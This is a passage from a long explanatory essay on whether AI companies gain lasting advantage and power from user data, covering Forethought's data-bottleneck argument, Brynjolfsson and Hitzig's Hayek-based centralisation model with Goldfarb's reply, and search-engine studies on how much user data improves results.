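The estimate also holds only if AI systems first become efficient learners. Kokotajlo guessed that an AI workforce might need 1,000 times as much data as a person. At that rate, recordings of 1,000 people would teach a system what one person learns in four months, roughly the length of a probation period in many professions.

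Cameras also miss most of what people are thinking. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, gathering enough data to begin would take months and the first attempt wouldn't work. He expects many such delays to add up to several years. Transformer also says such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods. Forethought responds that a good enough learner could cope with messy data, as people do. Reed doubts this too, because he expects automated researchers to be weaker at inventing wholly new approaches.

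### Would firms share their data?

Forethought is less sure that organisations would let anyone record them. If a company's advantage lies in what it knows, its competitors could end up using an AI trained on its records. AI companies understand this, and they currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

One of Forethought's answers is that AI developers could offer companies a very high price for their records. An AI trained on a company's records could create far more value across the economy than the company could earn from them on its own. The developer could therefore pay the company more than all its expected profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares.

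The best objection to this is in one of Forethought's own footnotes, which shows that companies might never agree to sell their data even when a deal could make them all richer. In its example, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls something scarce and captures $4. That leaves $1 for the two sellers, who previously had $2 between them. When all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less, so it would have done better to hold out.

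The sandwich companies have this power because the AI company needs all three. Many hospitals' billing records are probably similar enough that an AI company refused by one hospital could use another's. But rival AI companies could then buy similar records too, as the competition sceptics would expect, so the data that is easiest to buy is the least likely to give one buyer an advantage.

Forethought puts more weight on exclusive arrangements, in which the AI company trains a version of its model on one customer's records for that customer's use only. Many firms would probably accept this, but it gives up the benefit of pooling records across customers. A firm with 50 people in a role would supply about 17 years of experience in four months, compared with 333 years for 1,000 people, and the lessons would never reach the shared model. Forethought accepts that learning would be slower. Exclusive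 deals could still automate a great deal of work without producing a single system that has learned everybody's job.

Firms might also distrust the AI company's promises, and employees might resist training their replacements. Forethought thinks competition would overcome most of this, because once one firm in an industry adopts AI, others would fall behind if they waited. It guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. This reasoning doesn't apply to organizations without competitors, such as a tax office.

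### Who would be ahead

If the competition sceptics are right, no operator's user base gives it a lasting lead, and power over AI stays spread among several companies, with room for new ones to enter. Today's user base matters just as little on Forethought's view, but power could become concentrated, because a company with few users could get far ahead through research alone before the rest of the economy had supplied much data.

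Forethought's essay is about speed, but its example gives some idea of how large such a lead might be. Suppose a rival reaches human-level research four months after the leader and then moves at the same pace. Without data shortages, the leader has superintelligence after five months, when the rival is only a quarter of the way through its four-month first step. If shortages make every step 50% longer, the leader needs seven and a half months, and by then the rival is more than halfway through a six-month step. Data shortages would therefore make the race closer and give the rival more time to copy the leader.

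The sceptics' strongest argument here is that developers can copy one another. Abbott and Marar give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the leading models at a much lower cost and then published its code and weights for others to learn from. But a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have strong reasons to publish nothing, although its staff could still leave and share what they know.

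If the leader did stay ahead, then when it began gathering data from the economy it would need less data for each job than its rivals, could pay more for it, and could offer firms a better AI in return. Patel expects wide deployment to produce the lead, whereas in this scenario the lead comes first and helps to win customers. Close competition between AI companies today is compatible with both the sceptics' view and Forethought's, because on Forethought's account a large gap would open only once AI was doing most of the research.

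## The view that pooled knowledge moves decisions and power to the centre

A company might gain a lot of power from what people tell its AI system even if rival systems were just as good. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig think AI will let a few people at the centre of an organisation make decisions that people on the spot now have to make. If they are right, AI weakens an argument against central control that economists have used since 1945.

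### Facts that don't travel

The socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a central planning board with enough information could set an economy's prices and production targets efficiently. Friedrich Hayek (1945) replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board could ever have enough. The facts it would need are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind", because different people each hold pieces of them, and the pieces often contradict one another.

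He meant local knowledge, such as knowing that a machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty, rather than scientific knowledge, most of which a panel of good experts might have. He thought such local facts could not reach the centre as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The facts also go out of date quickly. He therefore concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

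That man still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and he learns it from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. Thousands of firms then use less tin without knowing why it rose.

Hayek's case for decentralised decisions relies on two limits. People can't easily put what they know into a form they can pass on, and nobody at the centre could process it all if they did. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI reduces both limits.

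### One headquarters and two cafés

The model starts from a theory of the firm by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything. A headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café. First, the parties settle who owns the cafés. Under central ownership, headquarters owns both, and under local ownership each manager owns one. Next, everyone decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, the cafés earn money and the parties bargain over it.

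Because people bargain over their shares after doing the work, they put in only as much effort as their own share will reward. The best ownership arrangement is the one that gets the most useful effort out of them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the money by a standard rule called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average amount it adds by joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join. A manager joins last in a third of the orders, and just after headquarters but before the other manager in a sixth. In the remaining half, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because the managers in this model can't do business with each other directly.

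Two numbers then decide the result:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a party's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of just one. It is at least 1.
- The local autonomy parameter, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that a manager could get by running her café without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra hour studying local tastes adds $60 to what a manager and headquarters can earn together from her café. If λ is 2, the hour adds $120 when headquarters controls both cafés. If α is 0.2, the hour adds only $12 when she has the café but must work without headquarters.

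She gets a third of what the hour adds when all three parties work together, whoever owns the cafés, so we can leave that share out of the comparison. Under central ownership she also gets a sixth of $120, which is $20. Under local ownership she instead gets a sixth of $60 plus half of $12, which is $16. She therefore has more reason to work hard in a café she doesn't own, because her effort is worth more inside the coordinated chain and she gets part of the difference.

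If α is 0.8 instead, she could manage quite well alone. Her reward under local ownership rises to $34 ($10 plus $24), while under central ownership it stays at $20.

The two rewards are equal when λ = 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns both cafés, so central ownership yields more in total whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α (Proposition 1). To meet this condition, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable when α is 0.2, and more than 3.4 times when α is 0.8. Central ownership can still yield more below that threshold if headquarters' efforts matter much more than the managers'.

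### When local knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add Hayek's point about local knowledge to the model by assuming that a café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, and that only its manager can hold this knowledge. When headquarters bargains with one manager, it can no longer threaten to run the other café without the other manager, so the gain from coordination disappears from that part of the bargain. The manager's $20 under central ownership falls to $10. Headquarters has the same reason to invest under central or local ownership. It follows that local ownership is better if local knowledge cannot be transferred, however large λ is (Proposition 2).

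With λ at 2, the manager's reward for the hour, leaving out the third that never changes, is:

| | She owns her café | Headquarters owns both |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can move, α = 0.2 | $16 | $20 |
| Knowledge can move, α = 0.8 | $34 | $20 |
| Knowledge cannot move, α = 0.2 | $16 | $10 |
| Knowledge cannot move, α = 0.8 | $34 | $10 |

AI's first effect, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, is to turn local knowledge into records that headquarters can own. Software can read old paper files. Models can learn skills from records of experts at work, such as transcripts and eye movements, and can find patterns nobody knew about, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper may once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now find out from its till data. Once the knowledge can be transferred, Proposition 1 applies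 again, and at α = 0.2 the advantage switches from the manager to headquarters.

The second effect is that AI increases how much information the centre can take in. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second. A larger version of the model has *N* similar managers, and headquarters can coordinate only *K* of their cafés. Central ownership then does better if λ is greater than (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can keep track of ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can keep track of them all. AI models that can read a thousand pages at once, or find the right record among millions, raise *K*.

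The jump from 12 to 1.2 is partly an artefact of the model, in which headquarters owns either all 100 cafés or none. A real chain that could coordinate only ten would probably keep those and let franchisees run the rest. The slides that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson showed at a workshop in September 2025 describe a smoother process, in which more knowledge moves to the centre as capacity grows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real firm, so their model shows which way AI might shift decisions and power, and under what conditions, but not by how much.

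### What might keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralisation. People still read faces better than machines, and they often cope better with rare cases. Some decisions can't wait for a signal to travel a long distance, which is why trading firms put computers next to exchanges and why a Mars rover has to steer itself. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licences can all block centralisation, and many people will want a human judge however capable the software is.

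They expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy. In their slides, they dismiss doubts about what AI can learn because the workshop was about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. That is fair enough at such a workshop, but their conclusion then depends on a very strong assumption. They also concede that local decisions may work better in times of upheaval. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change, and transformative AI would presumably change a great deal, so this exception could last for some time.

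Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that some knowledge can't simply be written down. A bank manager can sense during a meeting that something is wrong with a loan without being able to list the cues. Recording the meeting helps only partly, because somebody has to choose what to record and what counts as a good outcome. Other knowledge doesn't exist until someone takes a risk. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and the demand became clear only after the launch.

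This is a good argument against replacing markets with a planner. It is weaker against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, in which headquarters could belong to a company that competes with others and takes its own risks. Morita, for example, was at the top of Sony and overruled almost everyone below him.

### Cookies, supermarkets and politics

The early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each branch when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan rather than make one. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its software was writing restocking orders for each store. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from under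 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that spend more on information technology have also grown larger, more in sales than in staff.

The two companies are good examples of decisions moving to the centre once head office could see what was happening in the shops. The market share figures are weaker evidence, because a firm can grow huge through mergers or cheap supplies and still leave many decisions to its branch managers. None of this evidence involves transformative AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave testing whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions to future research.

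They also suggest that economic power would turn into political power. Larger firms can lobby harder, and companies whose AI systems search and summarise the news can influence what people read. People may also study less if AI reduces the rewards of education, which could weaken democracy, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this an open question. In an email to the columnist Thomas Edsall, Brynjolfsson called the risk of extreme economic and political concentration "very real" on the current path (quoted in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning*, 2026).

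The equations do not model politics, so this step needs separate support. In a 2023 Project Syndicate commentary, the economist Daron Acemoglu gave a reason to worry more about power than about information. He wrote that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible while five million people starved.

The workshop slides list Hitzig's affiliations as OpenAI and the Harvard Society of Fellows, whereas the written chapter mentions only Harvard. It's hard to say which way the OpenAI connection would bias the work, since an AI company's claim that its technology makes central control efficient could be a sales pitch or a warning. Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 after two years because of its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

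### Goldfarb's reply

The economist Avi Goldfarb agrees in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could centralise power in organisations, but thinks it could just as well decentralise it.

Goldfarb first argues that headquarters have tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, head office staff know about marketing and supply chains, while much of what the branches do is already in the manual. If AI makes expertise easy to move, a café owner might get good demand forecasts without a franchisor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards, but they still expect centralisation where λ is high and α is low.

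But AI may also change α. Goldfarb's second point is that individuals are gaining abilities that only organisations used to have. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. In the model, a café owner who can do her own forecasting and accounts has a higher α. If AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for λ rises from 1.6 to 3.4, and a chain with λ at 2 now falls below it. So AI can move both sides of the inequality, and we cannot tell from the model which will move further.

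Goldfarb adds that coordination doesn't require a common owner. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide payments and logistics to millions of small sellers who make their own decisions. Shopify is the better example, since Amazon also competes with many of its sellers.

Third, access may spread fast. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, a quicker start than the internet or the personal computer had. Goldfarb sees no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter why transformative AI would spread less widely. Wide access depends on several competing models and, ideally, open ones that anyone can download. So far, this condition has been met fairly well. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, observed in July, as Patel had, that the leading companies keep overtaking one another, and saw no clear path to a lasting lead. The same month, Mira Murati's company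 Thinking Machines released the full weights of a model that it had trained partly on data from other open models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

However, knowing how many people have access to AI isn't enough to determine who learns what from its use. A café owner who asks ChatGPT for a sales forecast gets help with her business but also shares her sales figures with OpenAI. She could instead run an open model on her own computer and get a forecast without sharing those figures with anyone. A billion people using one company's assistant would count as rapid diffusion in Goldfarb's figures, even though that company would receive everything they typed.

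Goldfarb doubts that conclusions about socialism can be drawn from a model of a firm, and remarks that one could just as easily infer a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism" from it. Spreading AI widely also has dangers, because it makes cyberattacks and advanced weapons available to more people. Both sides cite a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there will be billion-dollar companies with one employee. One person would make all the decisions in such a company, but an economy with a million of these companies would be very decentralised.

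### When the centre is an AI company

Headquarters in the model gains control because it owns the cafés and what the managers know. OpenAI and Google are outside suppliers that own neither. They see a chain's local knowledge only if its staff or software send it, and they can use it only as the contract permits. Business contracts often forbid training on customers' data. AI could therefore centralise decisions within Walmart while its AI supplier gained only a fee.

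Microsoft's Satya Nadella thinks suppliers gain more than that. In a July 2026 post, quoted at length in PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026), he argues that firms pay for AI twice, "once with money" and again with the knowledge they reveal to make it useful. An employee who keeps correcting a model's mistakes gradually records her own judgement. Nadella says this is knowledge in Hayek's sense, and that the supplier learns more and more about the customer while the customer learns very little about what the supplier has learned.

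He doesn't measure how much leaks. His remedy is for each firm to control its own learning, and Microsoft has an interest in selling firms the means to do so. Thinking Machines, which sells tools for customising models, makes a similar case in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It warns that a laboratory with one model for everybody benefits from absorbing whatever makes each customer distinct. Both companies sell remedies for the problem they describe. They may still be right, but the size of the problem is unknown.

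An operator could also gain bargaining power without learning any secrets, because customers can't do without its model. Under the Shapley rule, a chain and a single indispensable operator would split the gain from using AI equally. With two interchangeable operators, the chain would keep two thirds and each operator would get a sixth, and with five, the chain would keep five sixths. Competition between operators protects customers a good deal, as Goldfarb expects, if switching is easy. But if the model has learned the chain's business and the chain can't take that learning elsewhere, even five rivals may not help much.

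Some operators may also become owners of firms that use their systems. OpenAI (2025) announced that it was taking a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and runs accounting and IT firms, and would place its researchers and engineers inside them. Thrive's founder and chief executive, Joshua Kushner, said that the firms' expertise and real-world data could help improve models. Thrive keeps the intellectual property from the joint work, while OpenAI gains insight from watching its models in use, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push*. This puts OpenAI much closer to the role of the headquarters in the model, though the deal covers only one group of firms and OpenAI has disclosed only a stake, not control.

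Individual users have no lawyers to negotiate for them, and they may give up decisions without any change in ownership. Suppose ten million people let personal agents from one operator choose their internet provider. Each household could still overrule its agent, but if few bothered, the operator's engineers could move a large part of the market by changing how the agents compare offers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model doesn't cover this case, because in their model control comes from ownership.

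Patel, the competition sceptics, Forethought, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reach different conclusions largely because they assume different answers to questions of fact:

1. How much does a product that already has many users improve when it gets data from more of them?
2. Can AI models learn lasting skills from ordinary use, at scale, and pass them on to everyone?
3. Have the operators with the most users built the best models so far?
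4. How much can a system work out about a person from what that person types, says and connects?
5. Do laws, contracts and technical design let an operator pool what different customers reveal?
6. Does knowing a lot about people make it much easier to change their minds?
7. What could a company, a government or the system itself do with the knowledge, and who could stop them?

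## How much more user data improves a product: evidence from search engines

Web search provides the best evidence on how much a product with many users gains from having more of them. Google at first ranked pages by the links between them. It began to use records of what people clicked in 2001, according to Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*

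Clicks are easy to collect and give a search engine fairly clear feedback. If most people who type the same few words choose the third of ten links, the engine can move that link to the top for the next person. This is about the simplest form of across-user learning. Search engines log the searches, the links shown and the clicks, and a few have let economists study the logs or run experiments.

The effect of data is still hard to isolate. Results tend to be better for popular queries (a query is whatever the user types), but popular queries also tend to be easier to answer. For example, a search engine doesn't need much click data to work out what "facebook" means. The most useful studies therefore vary the amount of data while keeping the query the same.

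### How a small lead could become permanent

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) gives a formal model of the data feedback loop, with search as its main example. In the model, two firms take turns deciding how much to spend on improving their products. The firm with more users learns more about what users like, which lowers the cost of its next improvement. Users choose whichever product they currently prefer.

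Suppose the leader can raise its quality by one point for $1 million, while its smaller rival would have to pay $3 million (these figures are invented). If the rival makes the improvement, the leader can restore its advantage for $1 million. The rival's investors foresee this and don't fund the improvement, so the leader has little reason to spend anything either. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that from almost any initial difference in quality, the market "tips": one firm gets and keeps nearly all the users, and both firms almost stop innovating. The leader may also be able to take over a second market if its information about users is useful there too.

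Varian saw this kind of advantage as ordinary learning by doing, but Prüfer and Schottmüller think it is different. With ordinary learning, unit costs fall towards some minimum, which a rival can eventually approach if it keeps selling. In their model, quality has no maximum, and the leader can always make the next improvement more cheaply than its rival. They accept that a smaller firm could catch up if quality had a maximum. They also point out that a rival can hire away the leader's engineers but not its data. If the two firms had to share their data, the market would no longer tip for this reason, though consumers and firms together might not be better off.

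This theory holds only if more data makes a product noticeably better and users move to the better product. Researchers have measured both.

### One search engine with less and less data

Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, ran an experiment for Klein and colleagues in April 2020, days before it closed. Cliqz kept its algorithm and its index of web pages fixed and changed only its records of past clicks.

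The researchers drew 5,000 queries from a week of searches by German users, 1,000 from each of five popularity groups. Cliqz produced results for every query at 12 levels of data, from all of its records down to 0.1%. To imitate having half the data, it halved the recorded clicks on each link and rounded down. A link with ten clicks would keep five at the 50% level, one at the 10% level and none at the 1% level.

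Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated results for 493 of the queries at five of the data levels, along with Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. They did not know which engine had produced which results. They used a scale from 1 (no better than no results) to 7 (completely satisfying).

The ratings below come from the appendix to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* The last two columns show how many points Cliqz gained by using all of its data instead of half or a tenth of it.

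| Queries | Share of searches | Google | Bing | Cliqz | Half to all | A tenth to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 11% | 6.32 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Popular | 6% | 6.17 | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Less popular | 10% | 6.16 | 6.08 | 5.94 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Rare | 18% | 5.77 | 5.53 | 4.99 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Rarest | 56% | 5.70 | 5.46 | 4.70 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

For the most popular queries, Cliqz did as well with a tenth of its data as with all of it, and came within 0.2 points of Google. For the rarest queries, it was one point behind Google, and every increase in data still improved its results. The two groups of rare queries account for 74% of searches, so most of Google's advantage came from queries that hardly anyone else in the sample had made that week.

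Part of the gap comes from queries for which Cliqz returned no results. With all its data, it found nothing for 16 of the 493 queries, and with 1% of its data, it found nothing for 250. Google and Bing always found something. On the rarest queries, Cliqz's gap with Google shrinks to about half a point if we count only those for which Cliqz had results at every data level, though these were probably easier.

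Using all of its data instead of a tenth raised Cliqz's score on the rarest queries by 0.93 points. The remaining gap with Google was only slightly larger, so another tenfold increase in data would nearly close it if the score rose by as much again. But Klein and colleagues leave open whether more data could ever close the gap, because Google may also have had a better algorithm and a better index.

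They consider their estimates conservative because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller data sets, and because a truly small data set would have been noisier. However, rounding down the click counts has the opposite effect. A link with a single recorded click lost it whenever the experiment used less than all of Cliqz's data. If half of all clicks had gone missing at random, about half of those single clicks would have survived. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much data helps with rare queries, where single clicks are common.

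How rare a query is also depends on how many users are counted. Queries in the rarest group came up once that week among the users in the sample, but Google, with a billion users, must have seen many of them more often. Over a year on Bing, 38.7% of searches were for queries that people made fewer than 100 times, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026).

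### What Google's data would do for Bing

Bing is a better test than Cliqz of how more data affects a product with many users. Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 queries that nobody had made on Bing in the previous year, tracked them for the next year, and measured how often users clicked on the top result (the click-through rate).

The people who make a given search also change over time. Those who search for a news story on the first day may click more than those who look it up later to check a date. So the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different link at the top.

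They fitted the curve *r*(*n*) = *α* + *β*(*n*^(1−*θ*) − 1)/(1 − *θ*), where *r* is the click-through rate and *n* is the number of earlier searches for the same query. If *θ* is 0, the curve is a straight line, and every extra search adds the same amount to the click-through rate. As *θ* approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic, *α* + *β* ln *n*. They estimated *θ* at 0.95, which is nearly logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount, whether it goes from 100 searches to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

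Allcott and colleagues calculate that giving Bing 4.28 times as much data, which they treat as roughly what Google has, would raise the click-through rate on its top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, or about 13 more clicks per 1,000 searches. This increase in data is slightly more than two doublings, each worth about 0.6 percentage points. Another gain of the same size would require multiplying the data by 4.28 again, to about 18 times what Bing has now.

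The ratio may be too low. According to the paper, Google has 89% of the American desktop market and Bing has 11%, which suggests that Google has about eight times as much data. Those three doublings would take Bing to about 25.4% on the same curve.

A logarithmic relationship also limits how far ahead a leader can get. If two engines have *n*₁ and *n*₂ searches to learn from, the gap between their click-through rates is roughly 0.6 × log₂(*n*₁/*n*₂) points. The gap depends only on the ratio, so it stays the same when both engines double their data. It widens or narrows only if users switch from one engine to the other.

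Estimates from other engines are similar. According to Allcott and colleagues, an earlier study by Di He and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points when the number of searches for a query rose from 300 to 1,900, while the new curve gives 1.5 points for the same increase. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. It makes strong assumptions about why clicks change, and it applies a curve fitted to new queries to queries that are far more popular than new ones usually become.

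### Whether users follow quality

The rest of the paper is an experiment on people. In spring 2024, 2,354 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on a desktop or laptop computer, and the results cover the 1,461 who met the researchers' conditions and kept it for two months. Nearly all of them normally used Google. The researchers assigned these Google users at random to four groups:

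- The control group learned how to change its browser bookmarks, which had no effect on where people searched.
- The active choice group had to pick a default search engine and got help with the settings. Only 1.2% switched to Bing.
- The default change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days. Of the 81% who accepted, almost half were still using it two months later, many because they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.
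- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then chose again. Bing's share of searches during those weeks was 31%, 64% and 74% respectively. A third of the people who switched for $10 stayed with Bing once the money stopped.

Many people who would not have switched to Bing unpaid did so for a dollar, and a good number of them liked it better than they had expected. A large minority would not switch even for $25.

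The researchers also deliberately made Bing worse for half of the people who could earn $10, by having the extension secretly reverse the order of the results on each page. The click-through rate on the top link fell by 15 percentage points, about 12 times the gain that Google's data would bring, and people rated Bing lower. Yet Bing's later share among those who had accepted the money fell by only 3.4 points, though this estimate is imprecise and the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2024 American court ruling that mentions internal experiments in which Google also found that it could make its results considerably worse without losing much revenue.

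Allcott and colleagues then used these results to simulate the whole market. If users paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. If the only change were that Bing received Google's data, Google's share would stay at 88.9%. Even if users also paid attention and knew how good both engines were, the shared data would lower Google's share by less than half a percentage point.

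In these simulations, the data feedback loop adds only about 1% to the effect of any other change. If a new policy raised Bing's market share by ten points, the better results from having more users would add roughly another 0.1 points. To sustain itself, a loop needs each round to be about as large as the one before. The loop is stronger if users respond to quality as much as the imprecise estimate allows, but its effect is still small compared with that of habit and ignorance.

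These simulations are good evidence against a feedback loop that works quickly through users' choices. They leave out how firms decide what to invest, so they are weaker evidence against Prüfer and Schottmüller's mechanism, in which investors won't fund a rival's improvements.

Three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, a fourth has been a litigation consultant for Google, and Bing supplied the logs. Microsoft had told the European Commission that a new search engine would struggle to get enough data, so the small effect of sharing is not especially convenient for Microsoft.

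### A small engine and a large one

Klein and colleagues conclude that small engines cannot compete unless Google shares its data, whereas Allcott and colleagues find that sharing would hardly change the market. Both could be right, because Cliqz was much further behind Google than Bing was. If Google had 1,000 times as much data as Cliqz (another invented figure), Cliqz would need about ten doublings of its data to catch up, compared with two or three for Bing. The human ratings fit this explanation. When each group of queries is weighted by its share of searches, the average rating is about 5.9 for Google, 5.7 for Bing and 5.1 for Cliqz.

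Bing's gains on rare queries are also larger than its small average gain. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 1,000 extra searches for every query would raise the overall click-through rate by 1.55 points, with most of the increase coming from queries that have little data. More data may noticeably help a user who makes one obscure search a day, but someone who mostly types the names of websites wouldn't notice the difference.

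The studies also measure different outcomes. Klein and colleagues show that data improves results, but they did not test whether better results would make anyone change engines. They note that Bing added ChatGPT in February 2023 and that worldwide market shares barely changed over the next year and a half. They suggest this is because a better algorithm can do little against an advantage in data. It could equally be because users respond little to any improvement, as the upside-down results suggest.

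In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) tested the effect of removing a market leader's data from an app in China. The app suggests ways to complete a query as the user types, and some of its suggestions came from the market-leading search engine. For 108 days, the app withheld those suggestions from about half of 2.3 million users, and their click-through rate on suggestions fell by 4.6% in relative terms. Bing's gain of 1.29 points is a relative rise of about 5.5%. Heavy users clicked 6.3% less and light users 3.5% less, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (2023).

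The loss shrank from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few, apparently because the app was collecting more data of its own. Relying on the leader had slowed its learning. The app had lost the leader's finished suggestions, which depend on the leader's algorithm as well as its data, so data alone probably explains less than the full 4.6% fall in clicks on suggestions. Lei and colleagues also estimate that a 10% change in clicks on suggestions changes clicks on the top search result by only 1.85%, so a 4.6% fall would reduce clicks on that result by less than 1%.

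Data from many users can be more useful when a company also knows more about each user. Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, found that Yahoo's results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and that they improved more when Yahoo had longer search histories for those people. In the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they warn that studies that ignore this effect may underestimate the advantage of scale. The same effect seems plausible for AI systems with memory. For example, an operator can learn more from a user's rejection of an answer about dosages if it knows that the user is a nurse.

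There is less evidence outside search. According to Klein and colleagues, Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that predictions from Amazon's data became more accurate as the company's records covered a longer period, but the gains in accuracy got smaller.

### From queries to requests

People rarely send an AI system the same request twice. A search query is a few words long, but a request to ChatGPT may include a contract, earlier drafts and comments on their tone. If an operator needed separate feedback on every request, as Cliqz needed clicks on every query, nearly all of its requests would fall in the rarest group, and the operator with the most users would have a very large advantage.

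But language models apply what they learn from one request to others. Search engines do this too, though not very well. When Allcott and colleagues let Bing learn from the 50 queries most similar to each query, the estimated gain from Google's data rose only from 1.29 points to 1.49. A search for a very similar query was worth about 40% as much as a search for the query itself, but few queries had a match that similar. A language model that has learned to write a firm but polite letter to a landlord can write one to an airline without seeing many letters to airlines, so each kind of request needs less data of its own.

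Whether this helps smaller operators depends on how quality grows with data. If quality levels off, as it did for Cliqz's most popular queries, sharing lessons between requests brings every operator to that level sooner, and the leader's extra data adds little. If quality keeps rising with the logarithm of the data, the gap between operators still depends on the ratio of their data, however widely each lesson applies. The search studies include examples of both patterns.

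Some requests will still resemble rare queries, because their answers are specific facts that the model can't infer from similar cases. A model trained on extensive information about hospitals may still be wrong about which entrance of a certain hospital is open on Sundays. One user's correction could help the next visitor, and an operator with more users will receive more of these corrections.

Chat also gives less reliable feedback than clicks do, so an operator might need many more conversations than clicks to learn the same amount.

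Searchers' weak response to quality may not carry over to AI agents either. When Bing's results were in reverse order, people could scroll to the bottom and lose only a few seconds. An agent that pays the wrong bill does more harm, and its owner is more likely to look for a replacement. This would make the feedback loop stronger than it is in search. On the other hand, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of switching search engines at less than half a cent per fortnight, and the cost of leaving an assistant with a long memory would be far higher.

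## Whether AI models can learn from their users at scale

Conversations with an AI model rarely show whether it succeeded as clearly as a click on a search result does. To learn from them, the operator has to find signs of success or failure, turn them into numbers, and adjust billions of weights without degrading the model's existing abilities. Developers can now do all this, and at least one has done it several times a day. It is less clear how much skill the models gain from it.

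### From a reaction to new weights

Explicit signs of user satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, are easy to interpret but rare. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in 1,000, according to Han, Chen and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Implicit signs are far more common. Someone who rephrases a question was probably unhappy with the first answer, and someone who keeps a piece of suggested code probably liked it. Someone who abandons a task halfway may have been disappointed or may have been interrupted.

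The developer converts these signs into a reward, a number that is higher for better behaviour. Cursor, whose programming tool is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), has published an unusually clear example. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. So a suggestion has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only if the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it.

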